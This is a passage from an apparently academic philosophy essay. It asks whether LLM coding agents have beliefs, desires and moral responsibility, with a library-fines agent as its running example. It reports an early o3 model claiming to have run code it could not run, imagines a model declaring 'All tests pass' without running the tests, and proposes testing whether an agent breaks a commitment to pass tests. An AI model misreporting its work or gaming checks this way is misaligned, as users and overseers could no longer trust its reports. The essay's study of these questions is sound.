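Also in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the cultural values that models express in surveys. They found that the models' stated preferences varied a great deal with how the questions presented the options, and warned that small decisions about method could greatly affect the results. A set of choices can be coherent when every question has the same format and still change when the format does, so Mazeika's result doesn't show that a model's preferences stay the same when the questions are reworded.

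Even stable answers might reflect what the model has learned about people's opinions. A larger model knows more about which outcomes people consider better, and could rank them consistently without caring about any of them. Experimenters could test this by giving an agent tools to bring about either of two outcomes while it works on something else. If it consistently brought about the one it had ranked higher, however they worded its instructions, that would be much better evidence of a desire than its answers to a questionnaire.

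### Random draws and reasons

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they do:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions.
2. Such an agent must have original intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
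4. Language models have neither original intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible.

To support the fourth premise, Keshet points out that the program draws each token at random from the network's probabilities. A random draw involves no weighing of alternatives, and the involvement of chance in an action doesn't make anyone its author.

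Keshet is right about randomness, but a defender of agents need not claim that the choice lies in the random draw. Developers can remove the draw by having the program always take the most probable token, and an agent could still find and repair the error in the letters. The dispute is therefore about how the network arrives at its probabilities. Keshet says the network relies on statistical patterns and doesn't respond to reasons. He also says training involves no sampling, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning.

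The library agent does seem to respond to reasons in at least one sense. A failed test is a reason to look for another mistake, and the agent looks for one when a test fails and stops when they all pass. Keshet would reply that the agent doesn't recognise the failure as a reason or endorse its own response. That is a much stronger requirement. A dog that goes to the door because it hears its owner's key may not meet it either, but most people would still say that the dog expects its owner. So Keshet could be right about moral responsibility even if agents have beliefs and desires.

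He gives better evidence that models lack commitment when he describes one that says people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking them. Experimenters could check whether an agent can keep a commitment within a single task by having it agree not to edit the reminder letters, then making such edits the quickest way to pass the tests.

### The bacterium and the patient

Barandiaran and Almendros do not count language models as autonomous agents either, but their reasons come from biology. On their account, an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself as something separate from its surroundings. The conditions for its survival must give it norms, so that some things are good for it and others bad. It must also be the source of its interaction with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three requirements. It makes its own membrane, sugar is good for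 it because it lives on sugar, and it controls where it swims. A hospital patient also benefits from a nurse's care, but the care is the nurse's action, not the patient's.

They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions, because people build and maintain it and its goals come from outside. They accept that it partly meets the third when a scaffold lets its outputs shape its later inputs. They also argue that models have no norms of their own, because a model can often identify its errors when asked about them but never notices them unprompted. This argument is less convincing for agents. In the library example, the agent chose to run the tests, and a failed test revealed the mistake. People also discover many of their mistakes only when something goes wrong.

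Their more basic point is that nothing happens to the library agent if the tests fail. Pezzulo and colleagues made a similar point about what matters to living things. A person's desire to finish a crossword has little to do with survival, but Barandiaran and Almendros can explain it because they think a person's habits form a network that sustains itself as an organism does. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because writing well is part of the identity that her habits maintain. The library agent has no identity of this kind to preserve. An agent that kept its own projects going for years might be a harder case.

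Chai and Railton treat autonomy as only one of seven capacities involved in agency, all of which come in degrees. The others include representing the environment, having goals, planning and learning from results. By this standard, even a sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum that maps a room are limited agents. A coding agent would rank much higher for planning but low for setting its own goals. It could still have a false belief about where the tests are, since it doesn't need to have chosen the task to be wrong about that.

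### Playing a programmer

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Freire and colleagues favour this description because it accounts for a model's human-like conversation without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. On this view, the library agent says and does what a competent programmer would in its place, and it wants the tests to pass only in the sense that an actor playing Macbeth wants the crown.

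The agent really does change the library's fines, whereas an actor playing the king of Scotland doesn't become king. A closer comparison is an actor who plays a chess champion and actually wins her games. She would have to look for good moves, and it would be strange to say that she was only pretending. Shanahan and his colleagues acknowledge that a model playing a dangerous character could do real harm if it had the means to act.

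A model that is only playing a programmer would sometimes behave differently from one that wants the tests to pass. Suppose the tests take an hour to run. A model that was only continuing a story might write "All tests pass" immediately, because a programmer in the story would probably say that next. An agent that wanted the tests to pass would wait for the result. The research group Transluce reported in 2025 that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, which fits the role-play view well. Success on METR's tasks fits it less well, because METR scores the work and an agent can't succeed just by saying what a successful programmer would say.

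### Who wants the tests to pass?

If there is a desire for the library's tests to pass, something must have that desire. Even for a chatbot, Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is, because it could be the input as it passes through the network, the fixed operations that transform the input, or the hardware that runs them.

The weights are a poor candidate, because they may also be in use to write a poem for someone else at the same time. If one run of the model deletes a line that another run read a minute ago, the first represents the line as gone and the second as still there. If the weights had these beliefs, they would have contradictory beliefs about the file. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's lasting representations are in its weights, while the representations it is currently using are in its activations during a run. On that view, the weights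 could store the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but the belief that a test has just failed would belong to a single run.

The desire might instead belong to the character that the model portrays. To test this, the librarian could ask the agent to talk like a pirate while it works. If its messages changed but it kept repairing the fines in the same way, the desire would seem to belong to the run, and the pirate would seem to be only a style of speech. If the agent also stopped repairing the fines, it would be more reasonable to attribute the desire to the character.

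An agent's plan can outlast a single run. Suppose the agent writes "Next: fix the letters" in its notes in the evening, and the next morning a new run, perhaps of a different model, reads the note and finishes the job. An interpretationist could attribute this plan to the whole system of models, scaffold and notes, much as Leventov attributed plans to a whole series of models. Cicero's plans likewise belonged to a system that included a separate planning program. Someone who looks for original intentionality in the network's internal states would say that the note, like any writing, has only derived intentionality, and that nothing intends to fix the letters until a model reads it. But a person in dreamless sleep may still intend to post a letter in the morning, so the fact that nothing is running overnight doesn't show that the intention has gone.
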